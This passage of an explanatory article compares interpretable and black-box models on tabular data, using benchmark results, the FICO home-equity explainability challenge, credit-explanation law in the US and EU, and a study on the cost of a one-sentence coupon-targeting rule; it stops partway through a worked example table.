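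4. It gives each past case n a weight αₙ according to how well its vector matches that of the new case, and calculates p = Σ αₙyₙ, where yₙ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not.

The weights add up to 1. If three past borrowers had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second had defaulted, the predicted risk would be 30%. (The actual model averages several such calculations.) This last step is easy to follow, but the weights come from a network with 53 million parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters why one borrower gets more weight than another.

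On TabArena, TabPFN-3 without tuning beat tuned and ensembled versions of all three boosted-tree packages in over 80% of comparisons. Its successor, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), extended the lead in September. The table shows part of the September leaderboard.

| Model | Elo | Error gap |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking (more computation per prediction) | 1910 | 4.8% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 7.0% |
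| TabFM (Google) | 1780 | 6.1% |
| TabPFN-3 | 1631 | 11.0% |
| RealMLP (ordinary neural network), tuned and ensembled | 1474 | 14.3% |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1404 | 16.4% |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1394 | 16.1% |

Ratings from the two leaderboards are not comparable, because each rating depends on which models are included. LightGBM's error gap has roughly doubled since 2025, mainly because the best methods have improved. In the new table, TabPFN-3.5 should beat LightGBM about 93% of the time, and LightGBM's error is about 11% higher.

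The 2025 comparison between EBMs and boosted trees therefore understates how much accuracy users now lose by choosing a readable model. The September table doesn't include the EBM, but combining the two rough ratios would put its error almost a fifth above TabPFN-3.5's. In the earlier example, the AUCs would be about 0.839 for the EBM, 0.850 for LightGBM and 0.865 for TabPFN-3.5. A direct comparison could give a different result.

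The error gap can also exaggerate small differences. On two of the 51 datasets, the best models have AUCs above 0.997. Raising the AUC from 0.998 to 0.999 halves the error, which gives an error gap of 50%, but it corrects the ranking of only one pair in 1,000. Prior Labs points out that these two datasets account for most of TabFM's advantage over TabPFN-3.5 on this measure. None of these scores measures profit, and a more accurate model is not always more profitable.

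Several of the people who built TabArena now work at Prior Labs, so outside tests are useful. Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark*, an industry analyst's comparison updated in October 2026, tested 13 models on 19 datasets. Two other pretrained networks, LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular, ranked above TabPFN-3.5. All the pretrained networks ranked above LightGBM and CatBoost, and XGBoost finished last, just below logistic regression. The order of the top models is unsettled, but pretrained networks lead boosted trees in this test too.

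### Where trees still win

Boosted trees make predictions faster once trained. In the September results, a tuned CatBoost model took 0.04 seconds to score 1,000 rows and TabPFN-3.5 took 0.44. But tuning CatBoost took about 1,350 seconds per 1,000 rows, while training TabPFN-3.5 took under two. A retailer that retrains once a month and scores millions of products every night may still prefer trees. Companies can test the published TabPFN weights on their own data, but they need a commercial licence before using the predictions in their decisions.

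Prior Labs also offers to distil TabPFN-3, which means training a tree ensemble or a small network to imitate it on one dataset. The company says that Creditplus, a bank, will use distilled models to assist credit decisions in motor finance. Distillation makes predictions faster, but if it produces a large tree ensemble, the model is still a black box.

Trees are most competitive in accuracy on very large tables and on tables where the new cases belong to unfamiliar groups. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) covers such data with a second benchmark, BeyondArena, which has 142 datasets with up to a million training rows. Some of the datasets use grouped tests, in which a model learns from some hospitals or countries and predicts for others. At least one pretrained network beat the best conventional model on half of the datasets and matched it on another 20%. Conventional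 models won clearly on 42 datasets. A statistical analysis linked their advantage to only two properties, more than 100,000 training rows and a grouped test.

Trees share these wins with ordinary neural networks, which are trained from scratch on each dataset. By September, TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall on BeyondArena, and the models still ahead of it on large and grouped data were tuned ensembles of ordinary networks. TabPFN-3.5's results on grouped data come from a slightly easier test, because Prior Labs gave its models the column identifying each row's group in some datasets where the official procedure removes it.

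The evidence on very large tables conflicts. Prior Labs reports that, on 13 datasets with between 100,000 and a million rows, TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours. Purucker and colleagues, some of whom helped to create TabPFN-3, found that it fell far behind conventional models on their 22 datasets with more than 100,000 rows. Prior Labs tested only tables with at most 200 inputs, which may explain part of the difference. An organisation with a table this size has good reason to run its own comparison.

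### Shuffled rows and ordered time

TabArena chooses its test rows at random and excludes datasets for which this would be inappropriate. Most operational decisions, however, rely on models trained on past data and applied to later cases. A lender, for example, fits a model to past loans and applies it to future ones, after interest rates and the mix of applicants have changed. With a random split, the model trains on some loans from the same months as the test loans, which can make it look better than it will be in use.

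Purucker and colleagues describe two analysts who have the same record of card transactions. One wants to find past frauds for investigators to follow up, and a random split suits this because the cases to be checked come from the same period as the training data. The other wants to block fraud as it happens, and should train on everything before a certain date and test on what came after. The choice of split can also change which model looks best. When the researchers used random splits on two datasets that called for grouped ones, between a fifth and a quarter of all pairs of models switched order in the ranking.

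In BeyondArena, conventional models seemed to beat pretrained networks on time-ordered data, but the effect of time was no longer significant after controlling for dataset size. Of the time-ordered datasets, 57% have more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. BeyondArena's only readable models were linear and logistic regression, with no EBM or other modern additive model. The accuracy lost by using a readable model on time-ordered data, which matters most for operations, is therefore much less certain than the TabArena figures suggest.

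The best-known evidence that black boxes can be much more accurate on such data comes from retail forecasting. In the M5 competition of 2020, thousands of teams forecast daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores over the next 28 days. *M5 accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022) reports that the winner averaged several LightGBM models and had an error 22.4% lower than the best of the organisers' benchmarks. That benchmark was a form of exponential smoothing, which is easy to follow because it forecasts from a weighted average of past sales, with more weight on recent days. The improvement was much larger for total sales than for one product in one store, the level at which planners decide how much stock to send. None of the organisers' benchmarks was a modern additive model, so the competition did not show how accurate one would have been with the winner's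 information on prices and holidays.

Pretrained networks have since also been applied to forecasting. Prior Labs reports results on fev-bench, a collection of 100 forecasting tasks, measured against a naive forecast that repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. Chronos-2, a network from Amazon, cut the error by 35.5%, and a version of TabPFN-3 adapted for forecasting cut it by 30.6%. A combination of classical statistical methods cut it by 15.7% but failed on 11 tasks. The comparison includes no boosted trees, so it does not show whether these networks would beat a team that built LightGBM models as carefully as the M5 winner did. Some of the other networks had also seen part of the test data during training, and the organisers flagged this on 28% of the tasks for one of them.

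### Might a simple model exist anyway?

Benchmarks test the models that researchers happen to include. An EBM that loses to LightGBM does not prove that every readable model would lose, and Rudin's argument from noisy outcomes gives a reason to expect that a good one often exists. She developed it with Semenova and Parr in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022). The argument begins with the Rashomon set, named after Breiman's Rashomon effect. For a class of models F and a tolerance ε, it is

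R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε},

where L is the error and f* is the best model in F. With a lowest error of 20% and a tolerance of one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of 21% or less.

**Noise enlarges the set.** Suppose that chance reverses each yes-or-no outcome with probability q, where q is below one half. A model that would be wrong in a share e of cases without noise is now wrong in a share

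e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q = q + (1 − 2q)e.

If chance reverses a fraction q of outcomes, the difference in error between any two models is multiplied by 1 − 2q. For example, when chance reverses 30% of outcomes, errors of 2% and 10% become 30.8% and 34%, and the difference falls from 8 points to 3.2. With a tolerance of 5 points, this change brings the worse model into the set.

**A large set of models with near-best accuracy can include a simple one.** If a model disagrees with the best one in a share d of cases, and chance reverses a share q of outcomes, its error can be at most (1 − 2q)d higher. The model is therefore certain to be in the set of models within a tolerance ε of the best if d is no greater than ε/(1 − 2q). With a tolerance of 5 points, agreement with the best model on 95% of cases is enough when there is no noise, and 87.5% is enough when chance reverses 30% of outcomes.

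The argument assumes that, for the problem at hand, some simple model comes within this distance of the best one. This is plausible for tables with meaningful columns, because small trees and additive models can approximate many functions. But if the outcome depended on particular combinations of eight inputs, there might be no short rule list that came close, however large the set was.

By this argument, a good simple model is likely on noisy data but not guaranteed. Real noise is also less even than in this calculation, and may be heavy for some customers and light for others. Even if a simple model exists, finding it may take a long search. There may also be several, and two with the same overall error can disagree about many individual applicants. The theory gives a lender no reason to prefer one over the other.

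The set depends on both the tolerance and the best model available. A tolerance of five percentage points is easy to illustrate, but a large lender may care about a tenth of a point, and with a tolerance that small, the set may contain no simple model. In the AUC example, a lender willing to give up 0.02 could have used the EBM when the best alternative was LightGBM, because the EBM was only 0.011 behind. It is about 0.026 behind TabPFN-3.5, so it no longer qualifies.

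## Home-equity lending

A home-equity line of credit lets a homeowner borrow against the share of the house they own, drawing money as needed, up to a limit. The lender has to predict who will fall behind on payments, and in the United States and the European Union it may also have to explain a refusal. One set of these loans is now a standard test of whether a lender can do both well.

### The 2018 challenge

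The Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO) produces the credit scores that most large American lenders use. In April 2018, FICO launched an Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with partners including MIT, Oxford and the Department of Defense, and released a dataset for it (FICO, 2018).

*Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk* (Davis, Lo and colleagues, 2023) describes data on 10,459 borrowers who obtained a credit line between March 2000 and March 2002. Of these, 5,459 are classed as bad, meaning they were 90 days late at least once in the 24 months after opening the line. The 23 inputs come from credit bureau records and include the age of the borrower's accounts, past late payments and the share of credit limits in use. One input, the external risk estimate, is a summary score that FICO calculates from everything in the bureau's file.

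The data cover only approved applicants, so they contain no outcomes for those whom lenders rejected. The pneumonia records were similarly limited to patients in hospital. Defaults are also far more common in these data than in ordinary lending.

Entrants had to predict the outcome and explain their model, both as a whole and for individual borrowers. FICO also wanted the predicted risk to only rise or only fall as certain inputs increased, so that a longer credit history, for example, could never raise an applicant's predicted risk. It did not ask for a model that people could read in full.

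According to the team from Duke University, nobody knew the judging criteria in advance. The judges saw partial explanations for four borrowers and had to work out what the model would predict for each. They could not use the entrants' interactive displays or check how faithful an explanation was to its model. FICO reported that the winning score reflected how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who had not seen the prediction, and how long they took to read. A short explanation that happened to fit those four borrowers could therefore do well even if it misdescribed the model for other borrowers.

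IBM Research won the FICO challenge, and NYU's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge* reports that the university came second. The Duke team came first in a separate FICO evaluation, whose criteria it never learned, and received a recognition award.

*Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (2018) describes IBM's method, which produces a short set of rules. Each rule is a list of conditions, and the model approves anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. A hundred possible conditions would give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to list, so the algorithm starts with a few rules and finds the best selection among them. It then solves a second problem to find a new rule that would improve the result, adds that rule, and repeats.

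### The two-layer model

*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that works in four steps and has a structure resembling a traditional credit score. The Duke team, which included Rudin, chose this approach over building a black box and then explaining it.

1. Choose a few thresholds for each input, at the values that best separate borrowers who defaulted from those who did not.
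2. Give the applicant points for each threshold they fall on the wrong side of. Where risk may move in only one direction, these points cannot be negative.
3. Sort the 23 inputs into ten groups, or subscales, such as late payments or length of credit history. Add up the points in each subscale and convert the sum into a probability of default.
4. Multiply each subscale's probability by a weight of zero or more, add the results, and convert the total into a final probability.

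In symbols, subscale k and the final model are

rₖ = σ(bₖ + Σ fₚ(xₚ)) and r = σ(b + Σ αₖrₖ),

where fₚ gives the points for input p, the αₖ are the weights, bₖ and b are constants, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each subscale is a small additive model that someone can read without looking at the other nine.

The external risk estimate has its own subscale, with thresholds at 64, 71, 76 and 81. An applicant with an estimate of 61 is below all four and receives 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 = 2.893 points. Everyone with a recorded estimate also receives −1.094, so this applicant's total is 1.799. The team gives the risk as 81.9%, which implies a constant of about −0.29. The other rows of the table can be calculated from the same numbers.

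| External risk estimate | Points | Risk on this subscale |
|---|---|---|
| Below 64 | 1.799 | 82% |
| 64 to 70 | 1.017 | 67% |
| 71 to 75 | 0.269 | 50% |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 | 35% |
| 81 or more | −1.094 | 20% |

Improving from 63 to 64 greatly lowers an applicant's predicted risk, but improving further to 70 doesn't change it. This is a drawback of thresholds, though the applicant can at least see it.

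The demonstration applicant has a predicted risk of 95.2%, or 2.99 in log odds. The late-payment subscale contributes 1.973 to the log odds, and the length of credit history contributes 1.947. Their sum exceeds the total, so the other eight subscales and the constant must add up to about −0.93. Halving the late-payment contribution would reduce the risk only to 88%, and halving both contributions would reduce it to 74%.

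Chen and colleagues also list this applicant's four main reasons: a poor code for late payments in the past year, no more than 95% of accounts free of late payments, an average account age of 48 months or less, and an average account age of 69 months or less. The third reason implies the fourth, so the applicant learns only three distinct facts.

The 95.2% applies to a dataset in which more than half of the borrowers defaulted. If FICO had drawn its good and bad borrowers at random from a population with a 5% default rate, the same applicant's risk in that population would be about 49%. A lender that used the raw probabilities to set interest rates would overcharge nearly everyone, although the ranking of applicants would not change.

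The model is also only partly readable, because one of its 23 inputs is FICO's own summary score. An applicant can follow the arithmetic from the inputs onwards but cannot see how FICO arrived at a score of 61.

The team's software adds two simpler kinds of explanation. The first is a rule that holds for everyone in the data who meets its conditions. For example, the model predicts high risk for all 700 people with an external risk estimate of 63 or less and at least 73% of their revolving credit in use. These rules had about three conditions on average. They summarise the model's predictions but do not describe how it calculates them. The second kind shows similar past borrowers. In the team's example, four of the five had defaulted and one had not, so a loan officer can see that a prediction of high risk is sometimes wrong.

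### How much accuracy did it cost?

The Duke team tested each model on ten held-out portions of the data. It gave the competing models both the original inputs and the thresholds from the first step above.

| Model | AUC, original inputs | AUC, thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer model | – | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Neural network (two layers, sigmoid) | 0.750 | 0.800 |
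| Random forest | 0.744 | 0.757 |

The thresholds mattered more than the type of model. They raised logistic regression's score by 0.030 and the neural network's by 0.050, after which most of the models scored nearly the same. The two-layer model scored 0.024 higher than XGBoost did with the original inputs, but only 0.006 higher when both used thresholds. Results varied by 0.02 or more from one portion of the data to another.

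The AUC of 0.621 that the team reports for IBM's rules looks too low, given their accuracy of 71.1%. A model that answers only yes or no has an AUC equal to its average accuracy on the two classes, which must be close to 0.71 on data split this evenly. The rules do rank applicants less well than a probability would, but their AUC is probably higher than 0.621.

Davis and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about readable models. Their best neural network was right 74.75% of the time, compared with between 70% and 72% for simple rules and a shallow tree. However, they also tested Duke's model.

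| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Good borrowers refused | Defaulters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 74.75% | 0.814 | 28.3% | 22.4% |
| Two-layer model | 74.12% | 0.810 | 30.3% | 21.8% |
| Random forest | 73.77% | 0.798 | 29.7% | 23.0% |
| Shallow optimised tree | 72.28% | 0.742 | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| One rule | 70.71% | 0.706 | 31.1% | 27.6% |

The neural network is more accurate than the two-layer model by 0.63 percentage points, or about 12 of the 1,973 borrowers in each test, and the standard errors are close to a full point. It beats the single rule by about 80 borrowers. Whether a lender loses accuracy on these data by choosing a readable model therefore depends mostly on which one it tries. Davis and colleagues fairly object that the two-layer model needs an expert to group the inputs, but a lender presumably employs people who can sort 23 credit variables into ten groups.

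The single rule refuses anyone whose external risk estimate is below 72. Labeling every borrower bad would be correct 52% of the time, so FICO's existing score accounts for most of what any of these models can predict. The other 22 inputs add about four percentage points of accuracy.

The large benchmark by Erickson and colleagues includes the same home-equity data. The table shows AUCs for tuned models on these data and on two other lending datasets.

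| Model | Home-equity lines | German credit | Credit-card default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.799 | 0.782 | 0.783 |
| LightGBM | 0.799 | 0.792 | 0.785 |
| CatBoost | 0.798 | 0.795 | 0.785 |
| XGBoost | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.785 |

On home-equity lines, the additive model ties with the boosted trees. On credit cards it is slightly behind them, but a linear model scores only 0.745, so the additive model's curves close most of the gap between the linear model and the trees. The gap between the additive model and the trees is largest on the German data, but those data cover just 1,000 applicants, and the scores vary by about 0.02 between test splits.

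Davis and colleagues point out that even a small gain in accuracy could be worth a lot of money in a market this size. But accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, and a default usually costs far more than a lost customer. Based on the percentages in the table, among 1,000 borrowers who would repay and 1,000 who would default, the neural network would refuse about 20 fewer good borrowers than the two-layer model and accept about 6.5 more defaulters. If a default costs more than roughly three times the profit on a good loan, the two-layer model is cheaper despite its lower accuracy.

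This calculation uses the 50% cut-off that Davis and colleagues applied to every model. A lender would choose its own cut-off for each, and the errors are too uncertain to show which model is better. Still, the calculation shows that a gap of 0.63 points is no reason to buy a black box. A lender would learn more by running both models on its own recent applicants, since these loans date from before the 2008 financial crisis and the tests mixed the years at random. The Duke team argues that staff could also adjust a readable model's inputs when their meaning changes after an economic shock, much as an analyst could edit the asthma term in the pneumonia model.

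### What would have changed the decision?

A refused applicant may care less about the model than about what to do next. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have led to approval. In its simplest form, it solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < 0.5 and x′ ∈ A.

Here x is the applicant's actual record, x′ is the altered one, d is the distance between them, f is the predicted risk, and A is the set of changes the applicant could make. Without A, the altered record might be one in which the applicant had opened a first account ten years earlier.

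Davis and colleagues used a method called DiCE, which looks for several answers at once. It chooses altered records c₁ to cₖ to minimise

L = Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + λ₁ × (average distance of the cᵢ from x) − λ₂ × diversity(c₁, …, cₖ).

The first term penalises answers that fail to produce the desired outcome y. The second keeps them close to the real record, and the third rewards differences among them. The researchers blocked changes they considered impossible. For instance, an applicant's worst late payment ever cannot improve, and someone a lender has just refused cannot easily open more accounts.

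Raising the weight λ₁ produces answers with fewer changes but leaves more borrowers without an answer. At 0.5, the method found answers for all but 12 of the 1,973 test borrowers, with an average of 3.96 changes each. At 5, the average fell to 2.66 changes, but 119 borrowers got no answer. Davis and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until an answer appears.

One applicant in the study had a predicted risk of 63%, and the method identified three ways to lower it below 50%. All three involved reducing the number of credit requests in the past six months from the two-to-four range to one or two.

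| Other changes | New predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Go from under 4 months since the last late payment to more than 48 | 44% |
| Raise the average account age above 98 months and cut the number of accounts from 9–14 to at most one | 43% |
| Raise the share of accounts never paid late from 82% or less to more than 98% | 31% |

All three are correct answers about the model. The distance formula determines which change is smallest by weighing a four-year wait against closing a dozen accounts, and applicants would weigh these differently. The Duke team notes that finding out how burdensome each change would be for a particular person may be harder than predicting whether they will default.

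Davis and colleagues consider all three possible, if difficult, but the third looks nearly impossible. An applicant with ten accounts who has paid late on two would need 100 accounts in total to reach 98% by adding spotless ones. The researchers propose closing accounts instead, but closing an account does not erase its late payments from a credit file. They acknowledge a related problem with the second answer, which is that the method changes inputs separately, although closing nearly every account would also change several other inputs.

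Even with a readable model, a lender may have to choose which reason to give for a refusal. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) used IBM's algorithm on the FICO data to obtain two approval rules. The first sets a limit on debt and adds three more conditions, while the second requires low debt and no credit enquiry in the past two years. This gives seven basic reasons for refusal. High debt alone leads to refusal because it breaks both rules. A refused applicant with medium debt has failed the second rule and at least one of the three extra conditions in the first. If they failed two of those conditions, the method reports only the one listed first. The applicant could fix that problem, apply again, and be refused for the other one.

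A change that flips the prediction does not necessarily make someone a better borrower. An applicant whose predicted risk of default falls to 44% passes the cutoff, but 44 in every 100 such applicants would still be expected to default. Waiting a few months reduces the count of recent credit requests without changing the applicant's income or debts. The models learned which records tend to go with repayment, and nobody tested whether changing a record affects repayment.

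As published, the shallow tree in the 2023 study refuses people with an external risk estimate below 75 if their last credit request was more than a month ago, but only those below 68 if it was more recent. Someone with an estimate of 70 and no recent requests could therefore get approved by first applying for credit elsewhere. This may be an error in converting the tree's encoded values back into months, since Duke's rules associate recent requests with higher risk. Anyone who reads the rule can spot the problem, but the same pattern inside a neural network might go unnoticed and lead applicants to make pointless credit applications.

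The Duke team responds to worries about gaming by arguing that anything that improves a properly built score should also reduce the risk. Requiring predicted risk to move in a sensible direction with each input helps, and would have ruled out the tree's advice. But it cannot guarantee that people who close accounts to improve their score will be any more likely to repay.

### What the law requires

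In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B entitle applicants to the specific principal reasons for a refusal. A lender may not answer only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how each factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

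The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to give reasons for adverse credit decisions, but they do not require an interpretable model. In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons. It warned that lenders who rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them, which may not be possible for some models. The circular is guidance, and the Bureau can withdraw it without changing the duty to give reasons.

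Even with an open scorecard, a lender has some discretion over the principal reasons it gives. The commentary allows more than one way to choose them, including comparing the applicant with those who only just passed or with all applicants, so a lender can sometimes truthfully put either of two reasons first. Suppose someone scores 10 points for debt and 5 for credit history. If those who just passed average 30 and 20, debt has the larger shortfall, at 20 points against 15. If all applicants average 32 and 30, credit history has the larger shortfall, at 25 points against 22.

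The reasons given to a customer can be accurate but of little use. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes messages in which a credit agency praises a customer for using little credit and also warns that having fewer than five open accounts looks risky. The customer cannot tell whether to open another account.

European law requires more explanation of the method. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what the General Data Protection Regulation requires after an automated decision. The case concerned a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. Under the ruling, a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form they can understand. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that it could be sufficient to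 tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

The ruling partly resolves Rudin's complaint that the regulation did not make clear whether explanations had to be accurate. A company has to explain what it actually applied, so its explanation must be true of its model. But the court did not require an interpretable model, and a lender could comply with a black box if its counterfactuals were correct and clear.

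Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and rely on systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. This right, too, calls for a usable explanation of one decision, which a lender can give without publishing or simplifying its model.

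Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the same high-risk classification, so lenders need to check the amended text to see when Article 86 applies.

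## Targeting a mailed discount

A retailer that sends out an offer at random can directly estimate how much money a targeting model would make, whereas a lender that compares models by accuracy has to guess. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, made this estimate using a trial from December 2003. A US retailer, which sold goods ranging from coffee makers to refrigerators, mailed a random half of the 176,961 households on its list a coupon for $10 off their next purchase. It had about 150 facts about each household's past purchases. Zhang compared the most profitable black-box model he could build with a rule short enough for a shop assistant to recite, and he calls the difference in profit the cost of explanation.

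### Estimating the profit of a rule nobody used

Suppose an analyst proposes mailing only the households that bought something last Christmas. The retailer never tried this rule, but chance gave about half of all households the same treatment the rule would have given them. Some Christmas buyers got the coupon, and some of the other households did not. The analyst can use the profit from these households and ignore the rest. For any rule d, the estimated profit per household is

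Π̂(d) = (1/n) Σ [ d(xᵢ) × (Wᵢ/e) × (mYᵢ − c) + (1 − d(xᵢ)) × ((1 − Wᵢ)/(1 − e)) × mYᵢ ].

Here d(xᵢ) is 1 if the rule would mail a coupon to household i, and Wᵢ is 1 if the household received one. The chance of receiving it, e, was 0.5. Yᵢ is the household's December sales, m is the profit margin, which Zhang set at 45%, and c is the postage, 37 cents. Dividing by 0.5 counts each matching household twice, to make up for the half that did not match. An invented example with four households shows the arithmetic.

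| Household | Proposed rule | In the trial | Sales | Profit | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mail | Mailed | $100 | $44.63 | $89.26 |
| B | Mail | Not mailed | $0 | $0 | – |
| C | Don't mail | Not mailed | $20 | $9.00 | $18.00 |
| D | Don't mail | Mailed | $60 | $26.63 | – |

The counted amounts add up to $107.26, or about $26.82 for each of the four households. An analyst can score any number of rules this way from one trial. *Optimal Price Targeting* (Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal, 2021) extends the method to supermarket records, where prices did not vary at random. The analyst then has to work out how likely each price was in each week, and the estimate will be wrong if something missing from the data affected both prices and demand.

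The estimates are noisy even with a proper trial. Zhang fitted his rules on 80% of the households and tested them on the other 20%, or about 35,000. Only 3.6% of households bought anything that December, so each estimate is based on about 640 purchases.

### A rule in one sentence

Zhang's comprehensible policy must be a single sentence that is easy to follow and short enough to say in conversation, which he takes to mean no more than five conditions. The sentence must also be the whole rule applied to every customer, not a summary of a more complicated one. A customer who got no coupon can work out from the sentence which condition they failed.

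This standard is much stricter than being able to read and check a model. An additive model with 46 curves would not meet it, and neither would some one-line rules. For example, Zhang rules out inputs that come from an opaque calculation, which would exclude the single home-equity rule based on FICO's external risk estimate.

To get conditions from an input such as past November sales, Zhang divided households into those that spent nothing, those below the median among spenders ("low") and those above it ("high"). With 150 inputs, this gives 450 conditions, or 900 including their negations. A sentence can join conditions with "and", "or" or "one but not both", so there are 3² × 900³ sentences with three conditions, or about 6.6 billion. Scoring them all would have taken more than three weeks. He used a greedy search instead:

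1. Score every one-condition rule by its estimated profit on the training households, and keep the best.
2. Hold that condition fixed, try every way of adding a second, and keep the best.
3. Continue until the sentence has the planned number of conditions.

For three conditions, this means scoring 900 + 2,700 + 2,700 = 6,300 sentences. The search can miss the best sentence, because the best pair of conditions need not include the best single one. For two conditions, Zhang checked every possible sentence. The best one earned only 0.3 cents more per household than the one the greedy search found on the training data, and 8 cents less on the test households.

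Under the three-condition rule, a household gets the coupon if it bought at least two items over the past two Christmases and spent less than $200 in spring over the same period. It also gets one if its spending during last year's holiday promotion was low, meaning in the bottom half of households that spent something. Even this short rule is easy to misread. Zhang describes the last group as people who may have forgotten about the store, but a household that bought nothing in the promotion does not qualify on that condition.

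### What the sentence cost

| Method | Profit per test household | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network fitted to profit | $3.03 | $0.24 |
| Neural network fitted to the coupon's effect | $2.92 | $0.28 |
| Sentence with three conditions | $2.80 | $0.27 |
| Causal forest (many trees fitted to the coupon's effect) | $2.78 | $0.26 |
| Policy tree of depth 2 | $2.72 | $0.25 |
| Lasso (a linear model) | $2.70 | $0.27 |
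| Mail everyone | $2.42 | $0.23 |

Zhang estimates that a targeting policy stated in a sentence earned 23 cents less per household than the best black-box model, or 7.5% of that model's profit. The simpler policy still earned 38 cents (16%) more per household than mailing the discount to everyone, about 62% of the black-box model's gain over the same baseline.

The 23-cent difference is smaller than the standard error of either estimate. It corresponds to about 60 typical purchases out of the 640 or so behind each figure. Zhang finds no statistically significant difference in profit between the network and sentences with more than about three conditions. He also chose the network as his benchmark because it did best of four black boxes on the test households, so its estimated profit is probably a little too high. A retailer whose only black box was the causal forest would have lost nothing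 by switching to the sentence.

The network's advantage was much smaller on new households than on those used for fitting. On the households used for fitting, the network earned $3.84 and the sentence $2.76, so explanation appeared to cost more than a dollar. On new households, the network's profit fell by 81 cents, while the sentence's did not fall. Adding conditions to the sentence helped up to about eight, after which the sentences also began to fit chance patterns in the training data.

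The two methods chose very different households. They made the same decision for 75.9% of households, but mainly because each left more than 80% without a coupon. Two unrelated mailing lists of the same size would agree on about 70%. The sentence selected only a third of the households that the network selected. This resembles Breiman's Rashomon effect, because two dissimilar rules earned similar amounts, although noise in the estimates could be hiding a real difference in earnings.

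The profit formula does not subtract the $10 discount separately. If every December buyer with a coupon used it, the discount would cost about 36 cents per household mailed, as much as the postage. Subtracting that full cost would make mailing everyone look less profitable. It would probably affect the comparison between the network and the sentence much less, since both mail about 18% of households.

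### When a prediction error costs money

The coupon is worth mailing if it raises a household's expected sales by more than c/m = 0.37/0.45, or about $0.82. Suppose it would raise one household's sales by $6 and a model predicts $3. The retailer would mail the coupon either way, so the error doesn't affect profit. For another household, the true effect is $0.60 and the model predicts $1. The retailer mails the coupon, spends 37 cents on postage to earn 27 cents of margin, and loses 10 cents. The squared error is 9 for the first household and 0.16 for the second, so an algorithm that minimises squared error gives far more weight to the first error, even though only the second reduces profit.

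In general, if β is the true effect on sales, an error in estimating it costs |mβ − c| when it leads to the wrong action and nothing otherwise. Timoshenko and Waisman (2025), in *Policy-Aligned Estimation of Conditional Average Treatment Effects*, propose fitting the model with a focus on customers near the threshold, where small errors can change the decision. *Treatment Effect Estimation for Optimal Decision-Making* proves that widely used methods can be the best available for estimating effects and still not lead to the best decisions. Zhang's two neural networks match this pattern. The one fitted to profit earned 11 cents more than the one fitted to the coupon's effect. This difference is about half the cost of explanation, but it too is well within the margin of error.

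A model can also accurately predict the wrong quantity. A household whose refrigerator has just broken will probably spend a lot in December with or without a coupon. Predicting that spending correctly doesn't help the retailer decide whether to mail the household a coupon.

Smith and colleagues used many kinds of model to decide which shoppers should get a mayonnaise coupon, and found almost no correlation between how well a model predicted purchases and how much profit its coupons made. Machine-learning methods made between 30.7% less and 14.9% more profit than giving everyone a coupon. The most profitable model, with a gain of 16.7%, was a hierarchical logit, a statistical model of how each shopper chooses between products. The benchmark gaps in AUC therefore can't be converted into money without knowing which decisions the errors would change.

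### Fitting the rule or copying the black box

Zhang argues that a company that already has a profitable black box should fit a simple rule directly to profit instead of training the rule to imitate the black box. In an invented example, a shop has 700 customers, for whom the true gain from mailing a coupon is as follows.

| Past purchases | Households | Gain from mailing each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
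| Christmas only | 100 | +$3.00 | +$300 |
| Christmas and spring | 100 | −$2.00 | −$200 |
| Spring only | 200 | +$0.50 | +$100 |
| Neither | 300 | −$0.20 | −$60 |

With a perfect black box, the shop mails the discount to the "Christmas only" and "spring only" groups and gains $400. It wants a rule with one condition, which leaves four candidates.

| Mail households that | Gain | Households treated as the black box would treat them |
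|---|---|---|
| did not buy in spring | $240 | 200 |
| bought at Christmas | $100 | 400 |
| did not buy at Christmas | $40 | 300 |
| bought in spring | −$100 | 500 |

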